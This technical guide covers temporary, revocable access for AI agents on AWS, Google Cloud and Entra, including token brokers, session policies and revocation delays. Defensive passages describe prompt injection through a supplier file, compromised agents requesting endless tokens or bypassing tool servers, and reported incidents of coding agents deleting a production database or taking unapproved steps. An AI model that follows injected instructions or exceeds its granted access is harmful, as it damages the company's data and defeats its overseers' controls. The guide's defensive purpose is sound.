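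The company could create a smaller group for the agent. If the "deliveries" dataset has 12 tables, a group that can write only to those gives the agent 360 table-minutes. A group for each table would reduce that to 30, the same as the direct grant. JIT Groups reduces the work of setting this up, since a script can write the 400 entries in the policy file and the application creates a group only when someone first joins it. But each group would usually have one member and one job, so the company would lose the reduction in administrative work that made groups attractive.

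A small group can still be useful where a direct grant doesn't work. Google's deny rules can't have time limits, but they can refer to groups. The company could deny all software the right to alter production tables, make the agent's repair group an exception to the rule, and let the agent join for half an hour. Membership would give the agent both the writing role and the exemption, and both would end when the membership expired. If someone later gave the agent a permanent writing role by mistake, the deny rule would still block its writes outside the repair.

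On Google Cloud, however, the agent may not be able to join under its own identity. Google Cloud lists user accounts and service accounts as possible group members, but not agent identities. The company would then have to run the agent, or at least its repair program, under a service account. Google Cloud also advises against automatic expiry for service accounts in access groups, because removing one can interrupt a service. That advice makes sense when the agent's everyday work depends on the membership. It matters less here, because the agent's everyday role comes from outside the group and would survive the removal. But an expiry in the middle of a repair could still leave the table half rewritten.

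Entra allows agent identities in groups. According to Microsoft, an agent can request an access package, a bundle of rights that can include membership of a security group. The request goes through up to three stages of approval, and the membership expires on a set date unless the agent's sponsor, the person responsible for it, asks for an extension. Following Microsoft's instructions makes the package available to all agents in the directory, so approval may be the only thing that keeps an unrelated agent out of the table-writers group.

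A group membership can also give access to agents that never requested it. Microsoft says that in Foundry, its platform for building AI agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity. If the pipeline agent joins table-writers before it is published, every other unpublished agent in the project can write to the tables too. The company should publish the agent first, which gives it its own identity.

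For software that needs extra rights only at certain times, Google Cloud instead recommends creating a separate service account for each job, with access only to the resources that the job requires. One trusted part of the program then issues short-lived tokens for that account.

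## Temporary impersonation of a privileged account

With temporary impersonation, the pipeline agent repairs the table while acting as another account that can already write to it. The agent obtains a session credential for that account and sends it with each request, so the database checks the account's permissions instead of the agent's. Once the credential expires, requests that use it fail, and the agent returns to its everyday role.

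Impersonation can start without anyone editing an access policy or a group, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a change to spread through the cloud, and there are no expired bindings to clean up later. The privilege also comes with the credential rather than the agent's identity. If the company runs six copies of the agent and one obtains the credential, only that copy can write to the table, whereas a direct grant to their shared identity would let all six write to it.

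### Impersonation, shared passwords and delegation

Giving the agent the account's password would have a similar effect on the database, but the password would keep working until someone changed it, and sharing it would hide who used the account. Google Cloud's *Service account impersonation* explains that impersonation always involves two identities, the caller and the account it acts as, and that most audit logs record both. If a program instead signs in with a service account key, a long-lived secret that works much like a password, the log names the service account but not the person or program that used the key.

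Impersonation also differs from delegation. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define both terms for services that accept one security token and issue another in return. Their document, also known as RFC 8693, is an internet standard. If A impersonates B, A gets all of B's rights within some defined context, and a service that receives the token cannot tell A from B. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the token names both B, whose rights A is using, and A, the party that is acting. For the table repair, the two kinds of token would contain:

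```
IMPERSONATION             DELEGATION
  subject  table-writer     subject  table-writer
                            actor    pipeline-agent
```

To get a delegation token, the caller has to send proof of both the subject's and the actor's identities. If it sends only the subject's, it can only get an impersonation token. When a token passes through several services, each exchange can record a new actor and keep the earlier ones as a history. This history helps investigators, but Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to base its access decision only on the subject and the current actor.

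With a delegation token, the database could let people use the table-writer account's rights but refuse AI agents, if it could tell which actors are agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards have no consistent way to classify actors or represent them across different kinds of token. It proposes a common format, but it is one author's draft and not an adopted standard.

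The AWS and Google mechanisms partly fit each of the two definitions. As in impersonation, the access check uses the permissions of the account that the agent acts as, but the logs can also identify the caller.

### Assuming a role in AWS

In AWS, a "role" is closer to an account than to a bundle of permissions. It is an identity with its own permissions but no permanent password or key, and an authorised caller can "assume" it for a limited time.

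AWS's *AssumeRole* documents the call for temporarily assuming a role. An administrator first gives the role a trust policy, which specifies who can assume it, and a permissions policy, which specifies what it can do. If the caller and the role are in the same AWS account (a customer's separately administered set of resources), naming the caller in the trust policy is enough. If they are in different accounts, the caller's administrator must also allow the call.

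The caller then sends the role's identifier, a name for the session and, optionally, a duration. AWS checks the policies and returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token, which together make up the session credential. The duration can be from 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets at between one and 12 hours. A request for more than the maximum fails. If the caller doesn't specify a duration, the session lasts an hour, three times as long as the table repair takes.

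A request made with the role's credential has only the role's permissions, not the agent's own. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* says the caller "temporarily gives up its original permissions" for the role's. The agent can still read the pipeline logs with its everyday credential, so its program has to keep both credentials and choose the right one for each request. This is a little awkward, but it prevents some accidents, because a stray command that uses the everyday credential during the repair still can't alter the table.

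### Narrowing one session

By default, a session has all the role's permissions. The caller can reduce them by sending a session policy with the AssumeRole call. The session can then perform only the actions that both the role and the session policy allow. In AWS's example, a role can list, read, write and delete files in a storage bucket. The session policy leaves out deletion, so the session can only list, read and write files. Adding a second bucket to the session policy would have no effect, because the role has no access to it.

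A session policy written for the call can be at most 2,048 characters long. That is plenty for one table, but a policy that lists a few dozen tables by their full identifiers could exceed the limit.

Some AWS resources, such as storage buckets, have their own policies, which can give access directly to a role or to one particular session. According to AWS, a session policy limits access given to the role but not access given directly to the session. A session's identifier includes a name that the caller normally chooses, so an agent could get around the limit by choosing the session name in a bucket's policy. Administrators can prevent this by naming roles in these policies instead of sessions.

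For AI agents that use the Model Context Protocol, AWS recommends a separate AssumeRole call for each tool, with a session policy that allows only what the tool needs. One agent can then have a read-only credential for its reporting tool and one with write access for its repair tool. No credential can exceed the role's permissions. AWS also recommends a permissions boundary on every agent's role, which still limits the role if someone later widens its policy.

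A session policy can restrain an agent only if it comes from code that the agent can't change or avoid. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has. Session policies are optional, so an agent that can call AssumeRole itself can leave the policy out and get write access to all 400 production tables. AWS also acknowledges that agents with general-purpose tools, such as a command line, can bypass the tool servers. A session policy that the agent chooses limits the damage from a faulty tool or a stolen credential, but not from a compromised agent.

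### Role chaining

A caller can use its session in one role to assume another, which AWS calls role chaining. A chained session can last at most an hour, even if the second role's maximum is 12 hours. AWS's *Can I increase the duration of the IAM role chaining session?* confirms that customers can't raise this limit.

The limit affects many agents because they already run in a role. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a hosting service for agents, each agent has an execution role for its everyday work, so even its first AssumeRole call creates a chained session. The one-hour limit applies to each credential, not to the agent's total time in the second role. A 20-minute repair fits within one credential, while a three-hour rebuild would need at least three, and the program would have to obtain each new one before the previous one expired.

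When both roles are in the same AWS account, AWS suggests avoiding the chain by adding the extra permissions to the first role. For the pipeline agent, that would make its write access a standing privilege. Renewing the credential is more work but keeps the access temporary.

### Impersonating a service account in Google Cloud

Google Cloud compares its service account impersonation to AssumeRole. According to Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for a service account*, an administrator creates a "privilege-bearing" service account and gives it the roles that the task requires. The administrator then gives the caller the Service Account Token Creator role on that account. This role binding goes in the service account's own access policy, because Google treats a service account as a resource as well as an identity. The caller can then request an access token for the service account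 and use it until it expires.

The administrator should grant the Token Creator role only on the service account to be impersonated, because a caller with the role on the whole project could impersonate every service account in it.

A token lasts up to an hour by default, and an organisation can extend the maximum to 12 hours for accounts it selects. Google doesn't issue a refresh token to exchange for a new access token, so the caller has to repeat the impersonation when the token expires. Google's command-line tool can't set a token's lifetime, so an agent that needs only half an hour should use the API.

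| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent acts as | A role | A service account |
| Where administrators record who may do so | The role's trust policy and, in some cases, the caller's policies | The service account's access policy |
| Lifetime of a credential | 15 minutes to 12 hours, or at most one hour in a chain | Up to one hour, or 12 if the organisation allows it |
| Narrowing a single credential | A session policy | A Credential Access Boundary, for Cloud Storage only |
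| Passing through several accounts | One call for each role | One call that lists the whole chain |

Google's closest equivalent to a session policy is the Credential Access Boundary. In an example from Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview*, a service account can access every storage bucket a company owns, and the boundary restricts one token to a single customer's bucket. But these boundaries work only for Cloud Storage, Google's file store. For other services, Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* suggests creating several service accounts with different roles. If the company keeps its tables in an ordinary database, it would need 400 service accounts to limit each token to one table, which is no more practical than 400 single-table groups.

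A caller can also impersonate a service account through other service accounts. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts* describes a chain in which each account must have the Token Creator role on the next. Google calls this a delegation chain, but by the definitions in RFC 8693 it is impersonation, because the token represents only the last account. These chains make access harder to review, because a reviewer has to follow every path to find out who can write to the tables. For example, the pipeline agent might not have permission to impersonate the table-writing account, but could impersonate a deployment account that has permission.

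As with the repair group, the company can exempt the table-writing service account from a deny rule. Google Cloud suggests this for accounts used for temporary impersonation. The agent is then exempt only while it acts as that account.

### Token brokers

A short-lived credential is little protection if the agent can get another one on demand. Google Cloud warns that users with the Token Creator role can impersonate the service account "at any time to elevate their own access". It adds that they are less likely to change something sensitive by accident, because they must first take a deliberate step. The same is true of an AWS caller that can always assume a role.

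Suppose the pipeline agent has this right permanently and uses it for one repair a month. Someone who steals a half-hour token can write to the table for at most 30 minutes, but an attacker who controls the agent can keep requesting tokens and write to the table all month, just as with a permanent writing role. Reducing the token's lifetime to 15 minutes would shorten the thief's access but wouldn't stop the attacker from requesting more tokens.

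An AWS trust policy can require human users to enter a six-digit code from their authentication device. This doesn't work well for an agent, because if the agent could generate the code, anyone who controlled the agent could too.

The usual remedy is a token broker, a separate service that has the right to impersonate the privileged account. The agent can only send the broker requests. Once a request has passed the usual checks and any approval, the broker obtains a session credential and passes it to the agent. The broker also writes the session policy or access boundary, so the agent can't leave it out. In Google's version, the broker first gets a token with the account's full permissions and exchanges it for a narrower one, so it must never pass on the first token.

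The broker has standing privilege, since it can impersonate the privileged account at any time. If it serves many teams, whoever controls it can act as all their privileged accounts. The company should keep the broker small and run it separately from the agents. Google Cloud warns that people who can run code on a machine with an attached service account can act as that account. An agent that can run commands on the broker's machine could likewise act as the broker's account and skip the check.

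A company can also make the right to impersonate temporary. For example, Privileged Access Manager could give the agent the Token Creator role for half an hour after approval. Because an administrator can't place an entitlement on a single service account, the company should put the table-writing account in its own project. The agent could request a one-hour token in the last minute of the grant and keep using it for almost an hour after the grant ended. A broker avoids this by setting each token's lifetime itself.

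The software company Glean uses approved, temporary impersonation for engineers who need access to customers' Google Cloud projects. According to Glean's *Elevated access via impersonation*, an internal system handles approvals and revokes the access automatically. The customer's logs now identify each engineer, whereas previously they showed only a shared service account. This is Glean's description of its own system, so it shows that the method is practical but not how well it resists attack.

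### Who appears in the log

When several people and agents use one privileged account, an investigator can't tell from the account's name alone who changed a table. In AWS, the log entry for the AssumeRole call records the caller, while later entries record the role and the session name. The caller can choose a misleading session name unless a policy requires a particular one, and can choose a new name for each role in a chain.

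In 2021, AWS added a more durable label called SourceIdentity. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, the caller sets the label when assuming the first role and can't change it during the session. If the caller assumes a second role, the label carries over, and AWS refuses the request if the caller tries to set a different value. A role's trust policy can require the label and list the accepted values. Policies can also make later actions conditional on it. A chained request succeeds only if both the caller's policy and the next role's trust policy allow callers to set a source identity.

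AWS preserves the source identity label but doesn't check that it is true. AWS's *How to relate IAM role activity to corporate identity* traces one such label through four log entries. A user called user_1 assumes a role with the source identity "Admin", lists some roles, assumes a second role in another AWS account, and lists some policies there. The last entry contains the second role and the label "Admin", but not the name user_1, which appears only in the first entry. The label would have been more useful if a policy had required it to match the username, as another example in the article does. AWS's logs also omit the source identity when an AWS service carries out an action on a user's behalf.

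Google Cloud automatically records the caller, so nobody has to supply a label. In Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts*, a user creates a message topic while impersonating a service account, and the log entry lists the service account and, in a field called serviceAccountDelegationInfo, the user. Google Cloud also logs each token's creation, but only if an administrator has turned on Data Access logs.

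A token broker complicates this because the broker creates the token. Google's log would show that the broker had impersonated the table-writing account, and an investigator would need the broker's records to learn that it did so for the pipeline agent. On AWS, the broker can set the source identity to the agent's name. That label is more trustworthy than one supplied by the agent, because the broker has authenticated the agent and the agent can't alter the label.

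### The confused deputy problem

A privileged account or program can be led to use its authority for someone who isn't entitled to it. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, based on an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to change that file, even though the user didn't, and the billing data was lost.

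The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own directory permission, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but this would have blocked legitimate uses and required changes whenever someone added a sensitive file. He preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would have to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

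The same problem arises when one company assumes roles for many customers. In AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, a firm called Example Corp monitors its customers' cloud spending. Each customer creates a role that trusts Example Corp and gives the firm the role's identifier. This identifier isn't secret, so a second customer could submit the first customer's identifier as its own. Example Corp would then assume the first customer's role and might show the second customer the results.

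To prevent this, Example Corp gives each customer a different external ID, such as 12345 for the first and 67890 for the second. The first customer adds a condition to its trust policy that requires 12345. If the second customer asks Example Corp to use the first customer's role, Example Corp sends 67890 and AWS denies access. Example Corp has to assign the IDs itself, because a customer that chose its own could pick another customer's. The protection works only if Example Corp always sends the ID of the customer that made the request, but the IDs don't have to be secret.

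An AI agent can't reliably do the equivalent, because it reads instructions and data as the same kind of text. The pipeline agent might open a supplier's file that contains a hidden instruction to change the payments table. The supplier has no right to make that change, but the database will accept it if the agent's credential allows it. In a similar example from AWS, an agent should only query tables, but an outsider's input directs it to write or delete data elsewhere.

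A credential for a single table works somewhat like one of Hardy's capabilities. The agent can use it only for that table, whatever the supplier's file contains. It doesn't protect the rows in that table, and it doesn't help if the broker will issue a credential for any table the agent names. The broker is a deputy too, so it has to check what the requester is entitled to, not just whether the broker's own permissions cover the request.

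### The table repair through a role session

Suppose the company keeps its production tables in DynamoDB, an AWS database service that lets policies refer to individual tables. The administrator creates one role for repairs:

```
ROLE  table-writer
  trust policy        only "token-broker" may assume this role,
                      and it must set a source identity
  permissions policy  read and update rows in all 400 production tables
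```

After the load fails, the agent asks the broker for access to the shipments table. The engineer on call approves, and at 3:05 the broker calls AssumeRole:

```
ASSUME ROLE  called by "token-broker"
  role             table-writer
  session policy   read and update rows in table "shipments"
  duration         1,800 seconds
  session name     repair-shipments
  source identity  pipeline-agent
```

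The broker passes the resulting credential to the copy of the agent that asked for it. Until 3:35, that copy can update rows in the shipments table. It can't update the payments table, because the session policy doesn't cover that table, and it can't delete the shipments table, because neither policy allows that. The session policy makes the agent's access as narrow as a direct grant on one table would. Without it, the agent could write to all 400 tables, as it could by joining the table-writers group. The company needs only one role for all 400 tables because the broker fills in the table's name each time.

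The agent can't extend the credential past 3:35. If the repair needs longer, the agent's program should request another credential through the broker a few minutes before then, or stop at a point where the table is consistent. If the agent finishes early, at 3:27, it can't cancel the credential, whereas Google provides a call for withdrawing a grant. The program can delete its own copy, but any other copy will work until 3:35 unless an administrator revokes the session.

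## When temporary access actually ends

The pipeline agent has approval to write to the shipments table from 3:05 to 3:35, but its access may not stop at 3:35. Four events mark the end of temporary access, and they can happen at different times:

1. The approved period ends.
2. The provisioning service removes the rule that gave the access, such as a role binding or a group membership.
3. The removal takes effect everywhere, once every server that decides requests has the new rule.
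4. The last session credential expires.

Access through a direct grant with a time condition ends when the approved period ends. Access through group membership ends when the removal has taken effect everywhere, or sometimes later if an application relies on an old token. Access through impersonation normally ends when the last session credential expires, even if the caller lost the right to request new ones much earlier.

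### Expiry times and later edits

A time condition, such as the one in Google Cloud's *Configure temporary access* that ends on 1 July 2020, is part of the role binding. Any server that has the binding also has its expiry time, so it needs no further message to end the access. Session credentials work in much the same way, because AWS or Google sets the expiry when it issues them.

Google Cloud warns that when a grant ends, the role's removal takes time to propagate. A server that still has the old binding should refuse the agent anyway, because the time condition is no longer true.

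By contrast, when a membership in a Google group has an expiry time, Google removes the member only after that time has passed, according to Google Workspace. The removal then has to spread to the servers like any other change to the group.

If access ends through a later edit, a program also has to be running to make that edit. Suppose a company's own provisioning service adds the agent to a group at 3:05 for half an hour, crashes at 3:30 and restarts at 6:00. The agent stays in the group two hours and 25 minutes too long. The same crash wouldn't extend a binding with a time condition or a half-hour credential. Companies should therefore put the expiry time in the rule or credential wherever the cloud allows it.

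Even grants with a time condition need an edit to end access early. If the agent withdraws its grant at 3:27, the removal might take effect at 3:29. If the removal is unusually slow, the time condition still ends the access at 3:35.

### Propagation delays on Google Cloud

Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, updated in August 2026, gives these estimates:

| Change | Typical delay | Possible delay |
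|---|---|---|
| Editing an access policy or deny policy | 2 minutes | 7 minutes or longer |
| Adding or removing a group member | Several minutes | Hours or longer |
| Adding or removing a member of a nested group | Several minutes, but generally slower than an ordinary group | Hours or longer |

Adding someone to a group generally takes effect faster than removing them, which is the wrong way round for security. None of the estimates has an upper limit, so a company can't promise its auditors that a half-hour membership will end within, say, 40 minutes.

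The same delays use up the start of the approved period. If the agent joins the group at 3:05 but can't write to the table until 3:20, it has 15 minutes left for a 20-minute job. Slow removal might let it finish after 3:35, but a repair shouldn't be designed to depend on this.

While a change is spreading, some servers have the new rule and others still have the old one, so one of the agent's writes may succeed and the next may fail, even after the grant's status becomes active. The agent's program should keep retrying refused writes for a few minutes before reporting a failure or asking for more access.

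In May 2026, Joe Leon of the security company Aikido described a test of a similar delay. Aikido's researchers created a Google API key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests a second until they had received no valid response for several minutes. Some servers rejected the deleted key within seconds, but others accepted it for about 23 minutes. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* gives a median of around 16 minutes over ten trials. The deleted key no longer appeared in Google's console, but an attacker could keep sending requests until one reached a server that still accepted it. Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix".

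These figures are for API keys, not role bindings or group memberships, so they don't apply directly to the table repair. They are still a good reason not to treat a console's confirmation as proof that access has ended.

### Old tokens in Microsoft Entra

When an activation ends, Entra removes the member from the group within seconds, but according to Microsoft, an application that has cached the old membership may still let the user in. How long this lasts depends on the application. Caching can also make an application refuse a user who has just joined the group.

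An access token can act like a cache if an application reads the caller's groups from it. Microsoft says these tokens last an hour by default. If the agent gets a token at 3:34 and Entra removes the agent from the group at 3:35, the application could still treat the agent as a table writer until 4:34.

Some applications support continuous access evaluation, which lets certain events, such as an administrator revoking a user's sessions, end access before the token expires. Because these sessions rely on events and policy checks, Microsoft lets their tokens last up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives the normal lifetime as 60 to 90 minutes and warns that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". When a temporary membership ends, how soon access stops depends largely on whether that is one of the events that cut off the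 token. A company should test this in each application that its privileged groups control.

Koppala (2023), a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question, wrote that removal from a group could take up to a day to apply in services such as Exchange Online and SharePoint Online. An administrator who can't wait can revoke the user's sessions, but the remaining delay depends on how the application grants access.

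### Sessions that outlast their approval in AWS

Temporary Elevated Access Management (TEAM) is sample software that AWS publishes for customers to run themselves. It manages access for people, who sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for a company's staff. In AWS's *Solution workflow*, an engineer chooses an AWS account and a permission set, a bundle of permissions that Identity Center turns into a role in that account. The engineer also enters a start time, a duration and a reason. If an approver agrees, TEAM assigns the permission set to the engineer at the start time and deletes the assignment when the duration ends.

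Deleting the assignment prevents the engineer from opening new sessions, but it doesn't close sessions that are already open. AWS's *Security and resiliency considerations* explains that the requester chooses the approved duration, while an Identity Center administrator separately sets the session duration for everyone who uses the permission set. According to AWS, a session can last one to 12 hours, and the default is one hour.

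Suppose an engineer has approval from 3:00 to 4:00 and opens a new session in the last minute:

```
3:00    TEAM assigns the permission set
3:59    the engineer opens a new session
4:00    TEAM deletes the assignment
4:59    the session ends, if sessions last 1 hour
15:59   the session ends, if sessions last 12 hours
```

The engineer has access for 1 hour 59 minutes with one-hour sessions and for 12 hours 59 minutes with twelve-hour sessions. In general, access can last almost as long as the approved period plus one full session. AWS recommends short sessions, but an administrator can't set them to less than an hour, so even a half-hour approval can give almost 90 minutes of access. Revoking access early in TEAM has the same limitation because it also only deletes the assignment.

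TEAM's activity log covers the approved period plus one hour, on the assumption that sessions have the default length. With a twelve-hour session, it would omit the last 10 hours 59 minutes of the engineer's activity. By default, it also omits data events, such as changes to the rows of a DynamoDB table. An approver reviewing the log could see that the engineer had changed a table's settings, but not that they had rewritten its contents.

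### Revoking a live session

Suppose an administrator learns at 3:15 that someone has stolen the agent's credential for the table-writer role. AWS checks a session's permissions at every request, so a new deny rule can block a credential that AWS has already issued. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button in the AWS console that adds such a rule to the role. In simplified form, the rule is:

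```
DENY  every action on every resource
  if  AWS issued the credential before 03:15:30
```

AWS sets the cutoff time about 30 seconds in the future because the rule takes time to propagate, and someone could open a new session in the meantime.

The rule blocks every current session in the role, including those of legitimate users. If five other agents are repairing tables through the same role, all five lose access mid-repair. AWS warns that people can lose unsaved work. Legitimate users can continue once they have new credentials. AWS's command-line tool caches the old ones until they expire, so its users may have to clear the cache first. A thief who controls the agent can also return with a new credential if the token broker still accepts the agent's requests. The administrator should therefore block the agent at the broker before revoking the sessions.

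A narrower rule causes less disruption. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains how to deny only sessions with a particular source identity or session name. A rule against the source identity "pipeline-agent" would leave other agents working but stop all six copies of the pipeline agent. If the broker gives every session a different name, the administrator can stop just the stolen one. AWS says such policy updates might take a few minutes to take effect.

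The button doesn't work for TEAM sessions, because administrators can't edit the roles that Identity Center creates. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends preparing a deny rule that covers all the relevant AWS accounts, with a placeholder for a user's ID. In an emergency, the administrator replaces the placeholder with the engineer's ID, which blocks that engineer without affecting colleagues who use the same permission set.

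The administrator must then remove the engineer's assignments and end the engineer's sign-in session, according to AWS's *Revoke user access*. The deny rule has to stay in place for at least 12 hours. If the administrator deletes it sooner, a 12-hour session still open will start working again.

Nobody can revoke a service account's access token, according to Google Cloud. Instead, an administrator has to disable the service account, delete it or apply a deny policy to it. Disabling the account immediately cuts off every program that uses it. The administrator should then wait at least 60 minutes before enabling it again, or up to 12 hours if the organisation allows longer-lived tokens, so that the stolen token expires. If the company uses a separate service account for table repairs, only table repairs stop during the wait.

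### Revocations that arrive only in part

Some companies send their agents' calls through gateways, which keep copies of the agents' permissions to avoid consulting a central server each time. A revocation then has to reach every gateway. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when it reaches only half of them.

The researchers ran eight gateways in a network of 16 machines, where two receivers each had to pass revocations on to four of the gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a revocation, but the researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. Those four gateways kept accepting calls, and 112 of the 225 calls in each round changed a file or a database. No calls got through when the connection worked.

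All 30 rounds gave the same result because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the blocked gateways, so the experiment doesn't measure how often revocations fail in practice. It does show that the sender can receive every acknowledgement it expects while half the gateways still apply the old permissions.

Liu and colleagues also tested an AI agent that chose each call after seeing the result of the last one. When revocation worked, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent attempted afterwards. With the fault, they allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes. The researchers would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the change and a separate check of the files and databases has found no further effects during a set period.

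### Work that continues after access ends

Suppose that at 3:34 the agent starts a query that takes ten minutes to rewrite the table. If the database checks permissions only at the start of a query, this one will run until 3:44, whichever mechanism gave the agent its access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Someone also has to cancel the query in the database.

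An agent can also leave behind scheduled jobs, queued messages, or credentials for other programs. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that queues a job before an operator shuts it down. The operator gets confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token, and sees the agent's process exit. A worker on another machine then takes the job from the queue and runs it.

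Zhu and Wang reproduced this in a small set of tests without real cloud services. The late job still went through in two runs where they only cancelled the task, and in one where they only withdrew the authorisation centrally. It failed in two runs where they also made the service that would carry out the job refuse work under the old authorisation. The company could apply the same idea to table repairs by having the database check the agent's current permission when a queued job starts, instead of relying on the check made when the agent submitted it.

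### The table repair under each mechanism

The following timeline assumes that the engineer approves each request at 3:05, granting access for 30 minutes, and that the repair takes 20 minutes. It uses Google's typical two-minute delay for a policy change and counts the "several minutes" for a group change as five. The last column shows the latest time at which the agent, or someone who controls it, could still start a write.

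| Mechanism | Repair starts | Repair finishes | What happens at 3:35 | Access can last until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google grant with a time condition | 3:07 | 3:27 | The condition becomes false | 3:35 |
| Google group membership | 3:10 | 3:30 | Google removes the agent from the group | 3:40, or hours later if the removal is slow |
| Entra group membership, with an application that reads groups from a one-hour token | 3:05 | 3:25 | Entra removes the agent from the group | 4:34 |
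| Half-hour AWS credential from a token broker | 3:05 | 3:25 | The credential expires | 3:35 |
| Half-hour grant of the right to request one-hour Google tokens | 3:07 | 3:27 | The agent can no longer request tokens | 4:34 |

In the two cases that last until 4:34, the agent gets a one-hour token at 3:34. An agent that got its only token at the start of the repair would lose access at 4:05 or 4:07. A company should plan for access to last until 4:34, because an attacker who controls the agent would get the later token.

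The half-hour approval leaves ten minutes to spare. If a Google policy change takes seven minutes, the job would start at 3:12 and still finish in time, at 3:32. A group change could easily take more than ten minutes, so the company would probably approve longer memberships to be safe. The agent would have unnecessary access on every night when the change was fast.

The broker's AWS credential works immediately but lasts ten minutes longer than the repair. The Google grant starts later, but if the agent withdraws it at 3:27, access typically ends at 3:29. That gives the agent about 22 minutes of access, compared with 30 for the AWS credential. The broker could issue a 25-minute credential instead, but a slow repair might then need a second one.

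### Why surplus minutes matter more for software

A person who keeps access for five extra minutes can do only so much with it. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses the difference as a simple product:

surplus calls = calls per second × seconds of surplus access

In the timeline above, someone who makes one call a second could make 300 unauthorised calls in the Google group's five extra minutes, and 3,540 in the 59 extra minutes with a one-hour token. Software that makes 100 calls a second could make 30,000 and 354,000. An AI agent may need several seconds to decide on each step, but one step can be to run a program that updates rows as fast as the database accepts them.

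Parakhin proposes limiting a credential by the number of operations as well as by time. In a simulation with 100 calls a second, a credential that expired after 60 seconds allowed 6,000 calls after revocation, and a five-second delay in delivering the revocation message allowed 500. A credential valid for 50 operations allowed at most 50, however fast the agent worked. These results follow from the settings Parakhin chose and don't measure how a real cloud behaves.

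The limit's drawback is that the agent must return for a new credential whenever it runs out of operations. If the table repair updates 60,000 rows one at a time, the agent needs 1,200 credentials at a limit of 50 operations each. Updating the rows in batches would reduce that number, but each operation could then do more damage.

A single operation can also destroy a database. In April 2026, an AI coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. Nine seconds is too short for an administrator to notice the problem and revoke a credential, and much shorter than Google's typical delay for a policy change. To prevent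 such a deletion, a company has to exclude the right to delete the database from the agent's temporary access from the start.

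## Deciding what an AI agent may have for one task

A company has to decide in advance what a task needs if it wants to keep the right to delete a database out of an agent's temporary access. This is fairly easy for an ordinary service account, which runs a fixed program. An administrator can read the code, list the tables it uses and write a role to match. It is harder for an agent because, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, an agent chooses among its tools while it works, and the output of one step influences the next. To get the shipments load running again, the pipeline agent might have to change a column, rewrite rows or ask the supplier for a new file, depending on what it finds in the log.

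An agent's tools can also change while the agent stays the same. If the team that runs a tool server adds a function for sending email, every agent connected to that server may then be able to send email. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever an agent's tools change.

A human engineer improvises too, but if a supplier's file contained the line "now export the customer table", the engineer would probably report it. An agent may follow the instruction and request access to that table, for the reasons behind the confused deputy problem.

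An agent can take steps its user never approved, even when no attacker is involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes tests in which coding agents sometimes did this after receiving harmless requests. In one test, three of the four agents deleted a file called .env.old. Programs often keep passwords and keys in files with names like this.

Software can also ask for access far more often than a person would. An agent that makes one request a minute makes 1,440 a day. If whoever checks the requests wrongly approves one bad request in a thousand, an attacker who controlled the agent could get a bad request approved about once a day.

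### Whose identity the agent uses

A company can have an agent act as the user who gave it the task, under its own identity, or under a new identity created for each task. Microsoft warns that teams often don't decide which to use, so after an incident their logs show which tool the agent called but not who authorized the call.

Acting as the user suits a personal assistant because the agent can't open anything the user couldn't, but it usually gets access to everything the user can open. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with one common type of user token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs just two read-only tools and access to that repository.

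This arrangement works poorly for the pipeline agent. When the load fails at 2:51, no user has asked for anything, so the company would have to pick an engineer whose rights the agent would use every night. If that engineer activated a privileged role for other work, the agent might get that role too.

An agent with its own identity can have narrower rights than any engineer, and the logs record its actions under its own name. But people with fewer rights than the agent can use it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves (the "confused deputy" problem), so the agent's service has to check their rights as well as the agent's.

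A task is easiest to clean up after if the agent gets a new identity for it, because deleting that identity makes any leftover roles useless. But a person or system must make each new identity eligible for the right roles, and on Google Cloud the agent would typically wait two minutes for those roles to take effect. Nightly repairs would add 365 names to the logs in a year, and any control that depends on an agent's past behaviour, such as a limit on repeated requests, would reset each night.

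These drawbacks support Microsoft's July 2026 advice to keep the identity stable and put the time limit on role activations, tokens or approvals. Microsoft says most deployments already work this way because a stable identity is easier to manage over its lifetime. Each agent should also have a named owner and a written purpose. Surapani and colleagues favour the same combination, though they accept that other designs may suit some companies.

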